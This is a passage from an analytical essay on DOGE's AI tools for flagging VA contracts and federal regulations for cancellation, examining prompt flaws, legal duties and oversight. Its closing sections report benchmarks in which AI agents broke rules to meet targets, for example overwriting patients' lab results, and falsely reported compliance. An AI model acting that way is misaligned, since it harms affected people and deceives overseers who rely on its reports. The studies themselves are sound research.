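ProPublica found that the tool relied mostly on two rules, one about layers of distance from care and one about work that staff could easily do. Nearly every justification included some form of the phrase "direct patient care".

How directly a contract relates to patient care is a poor proxy for what the VA has to provide, though it is a reasonable first question for a health system and a model can often answer it from a short description. The model marked internet service for VA offices as munchable because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That description is accurate, but a modern hospital depends on its network, and the prompt did not include a question about what would happen to patients if a service stopped.

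The VA's own staff were using a similar proxy. According to *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), on the blog Bureaucracy Times, the department had a questionnaire that asked whether a contract provided direct care to veterans, required skills the VA could not hire for, or was merely administrative support. Lavingia seems to have automated much the same test. But an employee who knows the contract can answer those questions using facts that are not on the first few pages.

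The model also had to interpret several other terms. It was instructed to consider ending certain contracts if they were not "core medical/benefits", but was not told what counted as core. It was also instructed to spare equipment maintenance if the equipment was "critical", and to consider whether the price was "reasonable", but was given no comparable prices. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury under President Obama, said of judging the price, "This is hard for a human to figure out."

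Some instructions also conflicted. The prompt protected "maintenance of critical medical equipment" but listed "healthcare technology management" as a service to cut. Healthcare technology management is the usual name for maintaining medical equipment, so a contract to service scanners could fall under either rule.

The in-house test depended on facts about the VA rather than the contract. Lavingia listed call centers, recruiting, training and basic IT support among the jobs that VA staff could easily take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that contractors do such work more cheaply, and that moving it in-house could draw staff away from patients. Lavingia agreed that some of it might be better left to contractors, and said that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from taking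 on staff anyway.

He was right about the freeze, but oddly, the prompt did not account for it. *Breaking the PACT* (2026), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, is openly partisan, but it cites the VA's own workforce dashboard, which shows a net loss of 1,556 schedulers and 291 human resources specialists in fiscal year 2025. The VA may have been able in principle to do its own recruiting, but it was losing the staff who would have done it.

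Lavingia also adjusted the prompt after seeing earlier results. Its clarifications "based on past analysis errors" are numbered 2, 3 and 4, and each tells the model to mark more things munchable. He told ProPublica that a colleague at DOGE had probably complained that the script was not aggressive enough, and that he had presumably disagreed with the missing first item. If the people checking the output look only for contracts the tool failed to mark, every revision will add contracts to the list.

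By contrast, the prompt's seventeen exceptions protect audits, accreditation reviews and safety inspections, including checks of medical equipment like those that had ended up on the February list. These exceptions are the closest the prompt comes to protecting work that the law may require, although it never gives that as the reason. The model still flagged many audit and compliance contracts. Its output described one as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but marked it for cancellation as an administrative service.

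### Wrong values and a long list

The script marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". One of them was for a core part of the VA's own purchasing system, according to ProPublica.

The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the script had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model had picked up an irrelevant number from the page. The valuations added up to about $37 billion, more than half the value of all the VA's contracts, which should have exposed the problem. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors.

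An inflated value could easily affect which contracts officials look at first, even though it doesn't show whether the VA needs a service. Someone under orders to find billions in savings would naturally start with the biggest numbers.

### The ceiling-lift contract

One of the flagged contracts paid for preventive maintenance of ceiling lifts at VA medical centers, including three sites in Maryland. Staff use these hoists to reposition patients. The contract required proper maintenance and inspection of these "critical safety devices for employees and patients."

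On the first pass the model returned "Not found" for every field, so it had no vendor, value or description. On the second pass it marked the contract munchable. The stated reason was that the model was "without evidence that [the contract] involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and was "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

ProPublica does not explain why the model found nothing. The PDF may have been a scan that yielded no readable text, or the useful part may have come after the first 10,000 characters. In either case, the first pass worked as intended because the output indicated that the model had no information, but the script then prompted the model for a verdict anyway.

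The prompt told the model to label each contract "munchable", "not munchable", or "N/A", which was for modifications to existing contracts. There was no label for "cannot tell", so the model had to call an unreadable contract either munchable or not munchable. The criteria pushed it toward cancellation, because it was checking for a connection to patient care and unreadable text doesn't show one.

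This default treats missing text as a reason to stop a service. Whether text is missing depends on how someone scanned or laid out the file, not on whether the service is wasteful or required by law. The error is also hard to spot afterward. Lavingia said he delivered the list with the munchable contracts at the top. A contract the model could not read would have appeared there with a justification as fluent as the others, and a hurried reviewer would have had to notice the word "assuming" to catch the error.

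If the model had seen the contract's description of the lifts, it might well have spared them under the exception for critical equipment. A longer excerpt or a more careful model could have helped, but neither was necessary, because the script could have checked for "Not found" before the second pass and listed those contracts separately for a person to open.

That would have used up staff time, which Lavingia was trying to save. If the VA had kept every unreadable contract by default, it might also have paid for a useless service for a few more weeks. But that is much less harmful than leaving patient hoists uninspected, and officials can still cancel a contract once somebody has read it. The lift contract is not among the cancelled ones that ProPublica named.

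### Flagged services and the VA's legal duties

Under section 1710 of title 38 of the US Code, the VA "shall" furnish the hospital care and medical services that certain veterans need, especially those with disabilities connected to their military service, as far as appropriations allow. The section does not mention ceiling lifts or internet connections.

The VA could lawfully drop the firm that maintains the lifts, or the internet provider, as long as someone else took over the work, and the same was true of the firm that collects crop statistics. Judging either VA contract required information about who would do the work next, and the VA did not explain how it would bring services in-house while planning to cut tens of thousands of employees.

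The law is harder to apply to research contracts. Under Section 7303 of the same title, the VA "shall" carry out a program of medical research. ProPublica reported that the VA canceled flagged contracts including one to maintain a gene sequencer used to develop better cancer treatments and one for Columbia University to analyze blood for a research project. Both supported the kind of research that Congress ordered. But the law does not name these projects, and the VA could probably end one research project, though not all of them, and still have a research program.

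The only statute named in the published prompt text is the PACT Act, a 2022 law that greatly expanded health care and benefits for veterans. The prompt lists it among the services to cut, as "support for specific initiatives (like PACT Act)". Because the act is a law rather than an initiative, the VA cannot drop it, but it may not need every consultant who helps carry it out. The prompt gave the model no way to tell a consultant's slides from work that veterans' benefits depended on.

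It is not possible to tell from public information how many of the 2,000 contracts supported a legal duty in this stronger sense. Counting them would require matching each contract with a statute and with the VA's plan for replacing the work, and the department has published no such comparison. At a forum in June 2025, Benjamin Ambrose described losing a contract under which he had fixed errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. He said nobody was left at the VA to do this work. His is close to a clear case of a support contract on which a legal duty depended, but it is not known whether the script had flagged it.

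### The VA's defense

The VA defended the review. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that as far as the department knew, nobody had done anything like it before, and that it was "happy to set this commonsense precedent". He said VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before any decision. In March, the VA had said that the career experts responsible for a contract could stop its cancellation if they thought veterans would suffer.

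Lavingia, who passed his list to VA employees, likewise said that no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He also deserves some credit for publishing the code, because VA contractors could read the criteria and wrote to him with questions. The humanities grantees learned how DOGE had selected them only through a lawsuit.

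The numbers partly support this defense. Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) found a little over 650 contracts that the VA had terminated between January 20 and May 30, 2025, some of them before the script existed. That is less than a third of the number the script flagged, so officials did not cancel everything it flagged. By June, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen flagged contracts as cancelled, or about one percent of those flagged. The true figure may be much higher, because the VA had not given Congress a complete and accurate list of cancelled contracts. Even when a flagged contract was cancelled, officials might have chosen it without the script.

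The reviewers may not have had a fair chance to catch mistakes. An internal email from before Lavingia's analysis told staff that they could defend a contract in one sentence of no more than 255 characters, explaining why it was essential to the "statutory purposes" of the VA's health service. This was the right test, and the script did not apply it. But about forty words is very little space to identify a statute, explain how a contract supports it and say what would happen without the contract. One employee recalled having just a few hours to respond.

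The VA's inspector general later found that on February 21, 2025, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, clear them with senior managers and report back, according to Bureaucracy Times. Some offices did not finish, and the director of one of them said that VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

This also predates the script, so it is only indirect evidence of how staff handled Lavingia's list. But the inspector general counted at least 47 orders between February and June to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts, so the pressure seems to have continued while the script was in use. VA employees also told ProPublica that the process was too opaque for them to see who made the final decisions. If so, a specialist who found a mistake might not have known whom to tell.

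### The inspector general's report

In June 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to investigate the cancellations. In their letter, which the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs published, they suggested examining the AI tool, including which of the contracts Lavingia had identified were later terminated and whether using AI had broken any policy or law.

The report came out in September 2026. Of 2,210 contract actions reviewed, the VA had terminated 435 "for convenience", meaning the government judged that ending them was in its own interest. The other 1,775 had been reinstated or never terminated for convenience, according to *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026). The 435 were worth about $1.1 billion, compared with the $120.9 billion the department had first reported, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts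 after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026).

The inspector general found that the reviews were hurried but generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts, according to *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026). That is to the contracting officers' credit, but those requirements mostly concern how the government ends a contract and settles with the vendor. An agency can follow them and still lose a service it needs to do what Congress requires. VA officials said that the terminations had "no negative impact", a more important claim that is much harder to check.

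The inspector general made no recommendations, and the press accounts describe no finding about the AI tool, so it remains unclear how many of the 435 terminations began with it. In June 2025, VA officials were unwilling to say whether they would keep using the tool. Lavingia writes that he had deployed a more finished version in the VA's own cloud before DOGE dismissed him in May 2025.

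## The tool that sorted regulations by whether a statute requires them

The VA's script did not check what the law requires, but that was the first step in a tool DOGE built for cutting regulations. The tool used a language model to label each section of an agency's rules by whether a statute requires it, and DOGE proposed to delete the sections labeled as not required. The tool also gave the model the text of relevant statutes, which Fox and Lavingia had not supplied for the humanities grants or the veterans' contracts.

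DOGE called the tool the AI Deregulation Decision Tool, and also SweetREX, after its creator, DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. Sweet was a third-year economics undergraduate, and the tool ran mainly on Google's Gemini model, according to *FAR from the APA*, a 2026 Notice & Comment post by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform.

### The plan of July 2025

The Washington Post obtained a DOGE presentation dated July 1, 2025. According to the summary in Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, the tool would review about 200,000 federal regulations, and about 100,000 of them could be eliminated because federal law no longer required them. Agencies were to finish their lists by September 1, draft proposals that month, and get approval from the White House's regulatory office in October. They would finish taking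 public comments and issue final rules in November and December, in time to "relaunch America" by January 20, 2026. A White House spokesman said the work was at an early stage and that the White House had not approved any single plan.

DOGE also reported that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had supposedly used it to write "100% of deregulations". The tool also got the law wrong, as TechSpot's title indicates, and one staffer at an agency that tested it reported several errors, according to The Daily Beast. HUD has not published an error rate.

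The Daily Beast also mistook decisions in a spreadsheet for repeals when it wrote that DOGE had deleted more than a thousand regulations. Government Executive (2025) noted that an agency generally has to write a new regulation to overturn an old one, which typically takes a year. The agency publishes a proposal, considers public comments and then issues a final rule with its reasons.

DOGE promised that its tool would save 93 percent of the labor of revoking regulations. According to Mike Silver's *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, DOGE assumed that revoking one section takes attorneys 30 hours and policy analysts 6, and that the tool would cut the total to 2.4 hours. Silver, who spent more than 12 years at the CFPB and helped write a dozen of its proposed and final rules, found the 36-hour estimate harder to believe than the saving. Seven attorneys and economists had worked nearly full-time for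 over a year on one CFPB rule about loan officers' pay. He thought a smaller team could revoke it, but doubted that they could do so in 36 hours.

### What HUD's reviewers saw

In October 2025, the law firm Mintz (2025) described a lawsuit accusing HUD, the Office of Management and Budget, and others of failing to answer requests for records on AI in rulemaking. The legal group Democracy Forward eventually obtained HUD's training materials through such requests, and they became public in spring 2026. *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (HUD, 2026), as the materials are titled, explains the process in detail.

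The tool looked up which statutes an agency had cited as authority for a regulation and fetched their text from the official website of the US Code. It gave the model this text along with one section of the regulation. The results went into a spreadsheet with a row for each section and a column headed "Statutorily Required", which contained a yes or no and an explanation. Staff then agreed or disagreed with the answers.

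| Model's finding | Reviewer agrees | Reviewer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Section stays, but staff look for clauses to cut | Section goes, with about one sentence of explanation |
| Not required | Section goes, with no explanation | Section stays, with three or four sentences of explanation |

DOGE told staff that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". Staff therefore had to write more to keep a rule that the model recommended deleting than to delete one that it recommended keeping. They could also give a non-legal reason for deleting a section that the model had classified as required. A third option, "exclude", removed a section from the exercise, for example if HUD had negotiated it with the affected groups.

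Someone who knows the program can easily write three or four sentences, which is more than the 255 characters VA staff got to defend a contract. But over hundreds of rows the extra work adds up, and every shortcut leads to deletion.

DOGE's time budget is more worrying. DOGE allotted attorneys ten hours each for drafting the proposal, answering comments and drafting the final rule. The tool would cut each drafting task to half an hour and answering comments to twelve minutes. Those twelve minutes were supposed to cover more than 100,000 public comments. DOGE budgeted no attorney time, with or without the tool, for researching what the statute requires. Presumably the policy analysts were meant to do that research. The spreadsheet did have a column for a lawyer's sign-off, but DOGE said it would go through staff's changes with attorneys only "at times", "when they are available".

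### How many rules went

Nobody outside the government can say how many rules it repealed, or proposed to repeal, because of the tool. A person familiar with the records told FedScoop that neither the records nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, shows whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation. HUD did not answer questions about whether it had deployed the tool, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*.

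Government-wide totals give an upper limit for the plan's first months. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews regulations for the White House, counted 646 deregulatory actions between January and September 2025, including changes to guidance and policies. Only 218 of them changed the Code of Federal Regulations, where federal rules are collected, according to OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192*. One action can delete many sections, but those 218 would have had to delete an average of about 460 each to reach 100,000.

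Ascher and Lewis noted in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the "avalanche" of proposed repeals due at OIRA in the fall of 2025 had not appeared. In the first half of 2026, agencies issued 1,454 final rules, of which 110 were significant enough to get special review. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors deregulation and so had no reason to undercount, classified 59 of those 110 as deregulatory in *Mid-year 2026*.

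This is good evidence that DOGE did not delete half of all regulations. It is little evidence of the tool's accuracy either way, because drafting, public comments and reviews take time however good the list is. The idea has also continued after the plan ended. The Treasury has reported its own tool, which identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay on a Harvard law journal's website.

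### Why "required" is hard to establish

It is sometimes easy to tell whether a statute requires a regulation. If Congress orders an agency to set a deadline for appeals by regulation, for example, a statute requires the section that sets the deadline.

An agency cites a statute to show that it had the power to issue a rule, but the duty may be somewhere else in the law. Congress might put a command in one section, define its key term in another and add an exception in a later act. A tool that fetches only the cited sections can miss any of these. It can also miss court rulings. If a court has held that a vaguely worded statute entitles tenants to a hearing, a model that has only the statute could accurately report that the text does not mention one.

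A statute can also use "shall" to create a duty without specifying how to carry it out. Under the Fair Housing Act, HUD "shall" run its programs in a way that affirmatively furthers fair housing. The act does not specify what a regulation on this duty should contain, and HUD has replaced its regulation several times since 2015. A model could defensibly answer "not required" for every clause of the current version, but HUD would still have the duty.

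An agency may also need a group of rules even if it could do without any one of them. Suppose a statute entitles people to appeal, and an agency's regulation has one section on how to file, one on who hears the case and one on when to expect a decision. The agency could drop or rewrite any one of these, but if it drops all three, nobody can appeal. A model that judges one row at a time has the same difficulty here as it would with the EPA's climate grants. DOGE did consider links between sections, and the instructions explain how to repair a sentence that refers to a deleted definition, but that is much easier than noticing that the agency has deleted its last means of carrying out a duty.

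A correct "no" from the tool can also mislead someone who wants less regulation. For example, a CFPB rule bars companies from tying loan officers' pay to a loan's interest rate or other terms. Silver points out that if the CFPB revoked this provision, the statute behind it, which is far more onerous, would take effect automatically.

All this makes a "no" harder to check than a "yes". A lawyer can check a "yes" by reading the provision that the model cites, but to confirm a "no", the lawyer has to be satisfied that no provision or ruling anywhere requires the section. The Harvard essay makes a similar point about precedent, saying that a lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule fits one case, but not that it fits all of them. It advises agencies not to use outputs that take as much work to verify as to produce. HUD's reviewers could accept a "no" without writing anything.

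### Who settles what a statute means

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its authority, and they may not defer to the agency just because the law is unclear.

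The administration treats this as a reason to repeal. If an agency issued a rule under a reading of the statute that was reasonable but not the best one, the rule may now be unlawful. DOGE gave the tool nine criteria, which it said came from *Loper Bright* and Executive Order 14219, the order to list regulations for repeal. Seven follow the order's classes of rules, which concern legality and cost. DOGE added a criterion for rules that merely restate the statute, so following the law too closely could also count against a rule.

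These criteria confuse whether an agency had the power to make a rule, the question in *Loper Bright*, with whether it has a duty to keep one, the question in the "Statutorily Required" column. Many rules are lawful but optional. An agency can repeal those if it gives good reasons, but *Loper Bright* isn't a reason to repeal a lawful rule.

The decision also makes a careless repeal harder to defend. If HUD deletes a rule on the ground that no statute requires it, and tenants sue, the judge will interpret the statute independently and will not have to defer to HUD's reading or Gemini's.

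A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that it is "just infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgments under *Loper Bright*, because the Court described only vaguely how Congress can leave choices to agencies. This probably underrates current models, which can explain the competing readings of a statute quite well when they have the text and the cases. A bigger problem is that the column in HUD's spreadsheet allowed only yes or no, while an honest lawyer would often answer "probably" on a disputed statute.

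### An illustration of the error rate

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that statutes require 40 percent of the 200,000 regulations, and that the tool misses 5 percent of those:

200,000 × 0.40 = 80,000 required rules

80,000 × 0.05 = 4,000 required rules on the deletion list

Neither percentage is an estimate. Even a 5 percent miss rate would mean thousands of proposals to delete something Congress had ordered.

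If the tool labeled the other 120,000 rules correctly, the deletion list would have 124,000 entries, and about one in 31 would be wrong. Errors this rare would encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer who has just agreed with thirty correct labels will not look very hard at the next one. Even if reviewers caught nine in ten mistakes, 400 rules that a statute requires would remain on the list.

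Checking the 124,000 entries properly would be affordable. At an hour each, the work would keep about 60 lawyers busy for a year, which is not a lot for a plan to remove half of all federal regulation. Some entries would take more than an hour and others far less.

The mistakes would probably also be clustered, because if the tool failed to fetch one statute, it could mislabel every section that depends on it. A specialist would be more likely to notice a whole program's rules on the list than a single section, but the damage would be much greater if nobody did.

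### The arguments for and against the tool

Supporters argue that 200,000 regulations are too many to read by hand, and that some have surely outlived their purpose. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) argues that AI is well suited to searching the Code for duplication and for departures from what Congress wrote, so that staff know where to look. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises others on procedure, has also recommended AI for finding outdated or redundant rules and wrong cross-references, according to Skerry's *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a 2026 memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the practice.

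Supporters can also point out that after the tool lists a regulation, the agency must still propose the repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. DOGE's slides repeat that policy and legal teams "make all the decisions", and Ascher and Lewis quote DOGE's former general counsel as writing that human lawyers and policy experts still have "substantial work" to do after using AI. This is the best argument for the tool, and the process is a stronger safeguard than the humanities grantees or the VA's contractors had. But the administration has tried to shorten that process. Silver notes that a presidential memorandum of April 2025 and later guidance tell agencies to skip public comment, under an exception for "good cause", when they consider a rule plainly unlawful. An agency that did this because of a wrong label would not hear from the people most likely to correct the error.

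The critics mainly object that nobody can reconstruct why a model produced a given answer. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to explain its decisions, and courts set aside those that are "arbitrary" or rest on factors Congress did not want considered. Goodwin and Salem argue that if a model relied on such a factor, the agency has in effect relied on it too, without knowing it. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a union body, made a similar argument at a July 2026 panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. A court looks for a rational connection between the evidence and the decision, and may not be able to trace one through a "black box".

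This objection is weaker for the legal question than for the others. A judge deciding whether a statute requires a rule will read the statute, so it hardly matters how the model reached its answer. Judges are also reluctant to probe officials' minds, and mostly review the reasons an agency gives in writing. But Congress left it to the agency to judge whether a rule's costs exceed its benefits, so it matters a great deal whether an official actually made that judgment. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's choice has given up its duty to deliberate, however good the written explanation looks. They concede that full rubber-stamping may prove unrealistic.

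### The dispute over disclosure

A court can consider these objections only if somebody knows the agency used AI. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that challengers usually cannot find out. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules, and readers may not be able to detect it. Courts also presume that officials did their work properly. The humanities grantees overcame that presumption only because a judge ordered the government to hand over its emails and spreadsheets.

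Congress has required agencies since 2022 to publish inventories of their AI uses, but these don't list the rules the tools affected. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher argues that the Administrative Procedure Act already requires more disclosure, because courts have made agencies disclose the data behind a proposed rule and explain the computer models they used. His organization, Governing for Impact, tested this by filing a comment on a proposed personnel rule that asked whether the agency had used AI, with which prompts, and how staff had checked the output. He admits that the act may not cover every use. Skerry wants a clear notice on any rulemaking document that AI produced in whole or in part.

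Agencies have never had to name the employees or contractors who draft their rules, so it is fair to ask why they should have to disclose their use of software. Dooling answers that the old secrecy was tolerable as long as people could assume the agency controlled the writing. A notice on every document written with any help from AI would also tell readers very little, because nearly all documents would soon carry one.

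A narrower duty would be more useful. When an agency proposes to repeal a rule because a model found that no statute requires it, the agency could publish the rule's row from the spreadsheet, the list of statutes the model received and the prompt. The tool already produces the first two, so publishing them would take almost no work. Tenants' groups or lenders could then point out any missing statute. The slides mention more than 8,000 words of instructions in HUD's prompt, but HUD withheld material from that part of the presentation, including under the heading "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", citing an exemption for internal deliberations.

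## Tests of how language models handle law and pressure to save money

The officials who chose which grants and contracts to end in 2025 used old models and poor prompts. Lavingia's script for the VA ran on a model that was already out of date, while Fox's question about the humanities grants would have produced strange answers from almost any model. If the old models caused most of the damage, an agency could repeat the exercise in late 2026 with much less risk. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that newer models apply a law very well when someone supplies it and the question is simple. The results are less reassuring when a model has to find the law itself, or when following a rule would keep it from meeting a target.

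### Applying a law that someone supplies

The most favorable result comes from a routine dispute over a car accident. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that earlier researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger had won $750,000 for pain and suffering, and the court had to choose between Kansas law, which caps such awards at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which doesn't. A court in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a court in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state most closely connected to the case, which in this experiment was the state where both people lived. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time. The judges did so 52 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

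That comparison is a bit unfair to the judges, because the South Dakota standard leaves room for discretion. The task was also very clearly defined. GPT-5 received a judge's findings of fact, a brief from each side and the full text of every authority in the briefs, and only had to choose between two states. An official with a spreadsheet of grants has no briefs and may not know there is a legal question.

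Models do worse when several rules interact. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which possessions a bankrupt person can keep from creditors. Each state has its own exemptions and dollar limits, and under a federal rule, the state whose law applies depends on where the person lived during the 730 days before filing. The prompts included all the statutes. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, deducting for both errors and omissions. The best models scored above 0.9 on basic problems, but on advanced ones, with more property and more moves between states, no model scored above 0.63 on any task.

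The strongest models in that test, such as GPT-5 and o3, date from 2025. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tax returns. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 got only 38 to 40 percent of returns entirely right when they worked directly from the taxpayer's details and the official instructions. Web search raised this to between 48 and 66 percent. When they wrote a program to do the calculation and then debugged it, they got 92.5 to 100 percent.

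The low scores are partly due to strict grading, which counted a return as wrong if any line was wrong. The models got more than 80 percent of lines right. Tax instructions are also easier to interpret than statutes. But the same models improved a lot when they worked in steps and could check their results. The tools for the humanities grants and the veterans' contracts had a model decide in one or two passes and did not check its results.

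*DeonticBench* (2026), a set of 6,232 problems on taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing law, also found that leading models were still weak on its hardest problems and that more reasoning did not consistently help. In *DAR* (2026), Dou, Jurayj and colleagues let models look up statutes as they worked. This improved the best results, but weaker models often got worse at numerical problems. Small differences between scores in this field don't mean much, though. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) corrected 27 of the 300 reference answers in one tax benchmark, which could change a model's score by up to nine percentage points.

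### Finding the law

An agency has to search the US Code, which runs to about 33 million words, to find out what the law requires of it. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues built a system called STARA for this type of search (*What Is the Law?*, 2025). It splits a legal code into small pieces and attaches the headings, definitions and opening words that each piece depends on. A language model then judges every piece that passes a keyword filter.

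In one of their tests, STARA looked for the reports that Congress requires from agencies, which is close to what DOGE needed to know. It found 99.5 percent of the 1,449 relevant sections on the House Clerk's list and another 5,365 that were not on it. The researchers checked a sample of its results and found that 96 percent were correct.

These duties include an annual report from the Federal Reserve on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins. The government suspended production of the coins for circulation by 2012, and the Fed has asked Congress to drop the requirement ever since. A model looking for waste would be right to flag this report, but the law would still require the Fed to file it.

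STARA ran on Llama 3.3, a mid-sized open model from 2024, yet it found 99.8 percent of the known federal criminal statutes. The research tools that OpenAI and Google were selling in early 2025 found 4 and 14 percent. Westlaw's legal survey tool found 7 percent and listed 121 provisions that do not exist. Current research tools would surely find more, but preparing the legal text properly evidently mattered more than using the newest model.

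STARA did less well on state unemployment law. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state's law contains a certain provision. STARA answered 83 percent correctly, Lexis+ AI 64 percent and Westlaw's tool 58 percent. Westlaw's tool often confused neighboring rules, for example by treating a power to deduct child support from benefits as a power to deduct food stamp debts. The answer key came from Labor Department attorneys, who had missed 135 provisions that STARA found. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92 percent.

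For a cancellation list, overall accuracy matters less than how many legal duties the tool misses. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions in the answer key. STARA still missed 11 percent after the corrections, partly because its keyword filter dropped provisions with unusual wording and partly because some rules were in regulations, which it did not search. The illustration of DOGE's regulation tool assumed that the tool missed 5 percent of required rules. At 11 percent, the deletion list would contain 8,800 required rules instead of 4,000.

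Stanford RegLab (2025) and San Francisco's City Attorney also used STARA to look for "policy sludge" to cut, starting with reports that the law requires. They listed the legal duties first, so the city knew from the start which reports it could drop only by changing the law.

### Rules that stand in the way of a target

A model can break a rule it has been given. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety limit. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run commands and edit files over many steps. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model treated the other patients' lab results as data entry errors and overwrote them.

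Each scenario had two prompts. One stated the target and what depended on it, and the other demanded that the agent reach it. The table gives the share of runs with a deliberate violation for five of the twelve models.

| Model | Target stated | Target demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
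| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Newer models were not reliably better. The overall violation rate rose from 6.3 to 21.2 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0 to 62.8 percent between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. It fell in five of the nine model families, but only the two increases were clearly more than chance. Ignorance doesn't explain much of the misconduct, because when the researchers had the models grade their own runs afterward, seven of the eleven that had committed violations labeled at least 82 percent of them unethical. The scenarios are artificial and AI judges did the scoring, so these numbers are not estimates of how often agents misbehave at work. But Claude Opus 4.7's result suggests that the problem is avoidable.

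*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is the successor most relevant to agencies. It has 97 office tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking a rule, such as releasing a payment that lacks a second signature. In one version the user states the rule, and in another the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to. The user cannot waive the rule in either version, just as an agency head cannot waive a statute.

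On average, the twelve models broke the rule in 4.7 percent of runs when the user stated it and in 32.2 percent when it was in a document. When Lee and colleagues added instructions to keep going until the task was done, with automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped, the rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 percent. In 98.3 percent of the violations under this pressure where the rule was in a document, the rule had appeared in the agent's results before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of the 98 cases that the researchers examined more closely, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning.

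Statutes are usually in documents, so this is a concern for an agency that plans to give a model a folder of laws and a savings goal. Writing the mandate into the prompt may be an easy precaution. But when the rules were in documents and the models were under pressure, results ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b. All twelve models were open, and the proprietary models that agencies often use could be better or worse.

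The agents' reports did not reliably reveal violations. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 sampled runs where the violation occurred only under pressure. An official who reads only the explanation column of a spreadsheet could miss the same kind of problem.

The 2025 tools produced labels and did not take actions, so the violation rates don't apply to them directly. The tools still faced a conflict between saving money and following the law, because DOGE's estimate that 10 percent of the VA's contract spending was waste worked as a target. A model that favors the target over the rule could mark a legally required program for termination just as easily as it releases an unsigned payment. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents similarly tend to put the task ahead of the law.

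### Prompts that signal the wanted answer

McMahon suspected sycophancy in ChatGPT's answers, which is different from following a bad instruction. Lavingia told the model to mark contracts several layers removed from patient care, so a model that marked them was doing what he asked. Exaggerating the number of layers to please him would have been sycophantic.

To distinguish the effect of pressure from the effect of evidence, researchers keep the facts the same and change only the nudge. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes a test that nudges a model toward a view and then toward its opposite. The nudges contain no new evidence, so if the answer shifts with the nudge both times, the model is giving in to pressure. *SyPS* (2026) gives an example in which someone asks whether it is wrong to want payment for "emotional labor". A model's first verdict was that the person was in the wrong,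 but the verdict changed when the user worded the question to seek validation.

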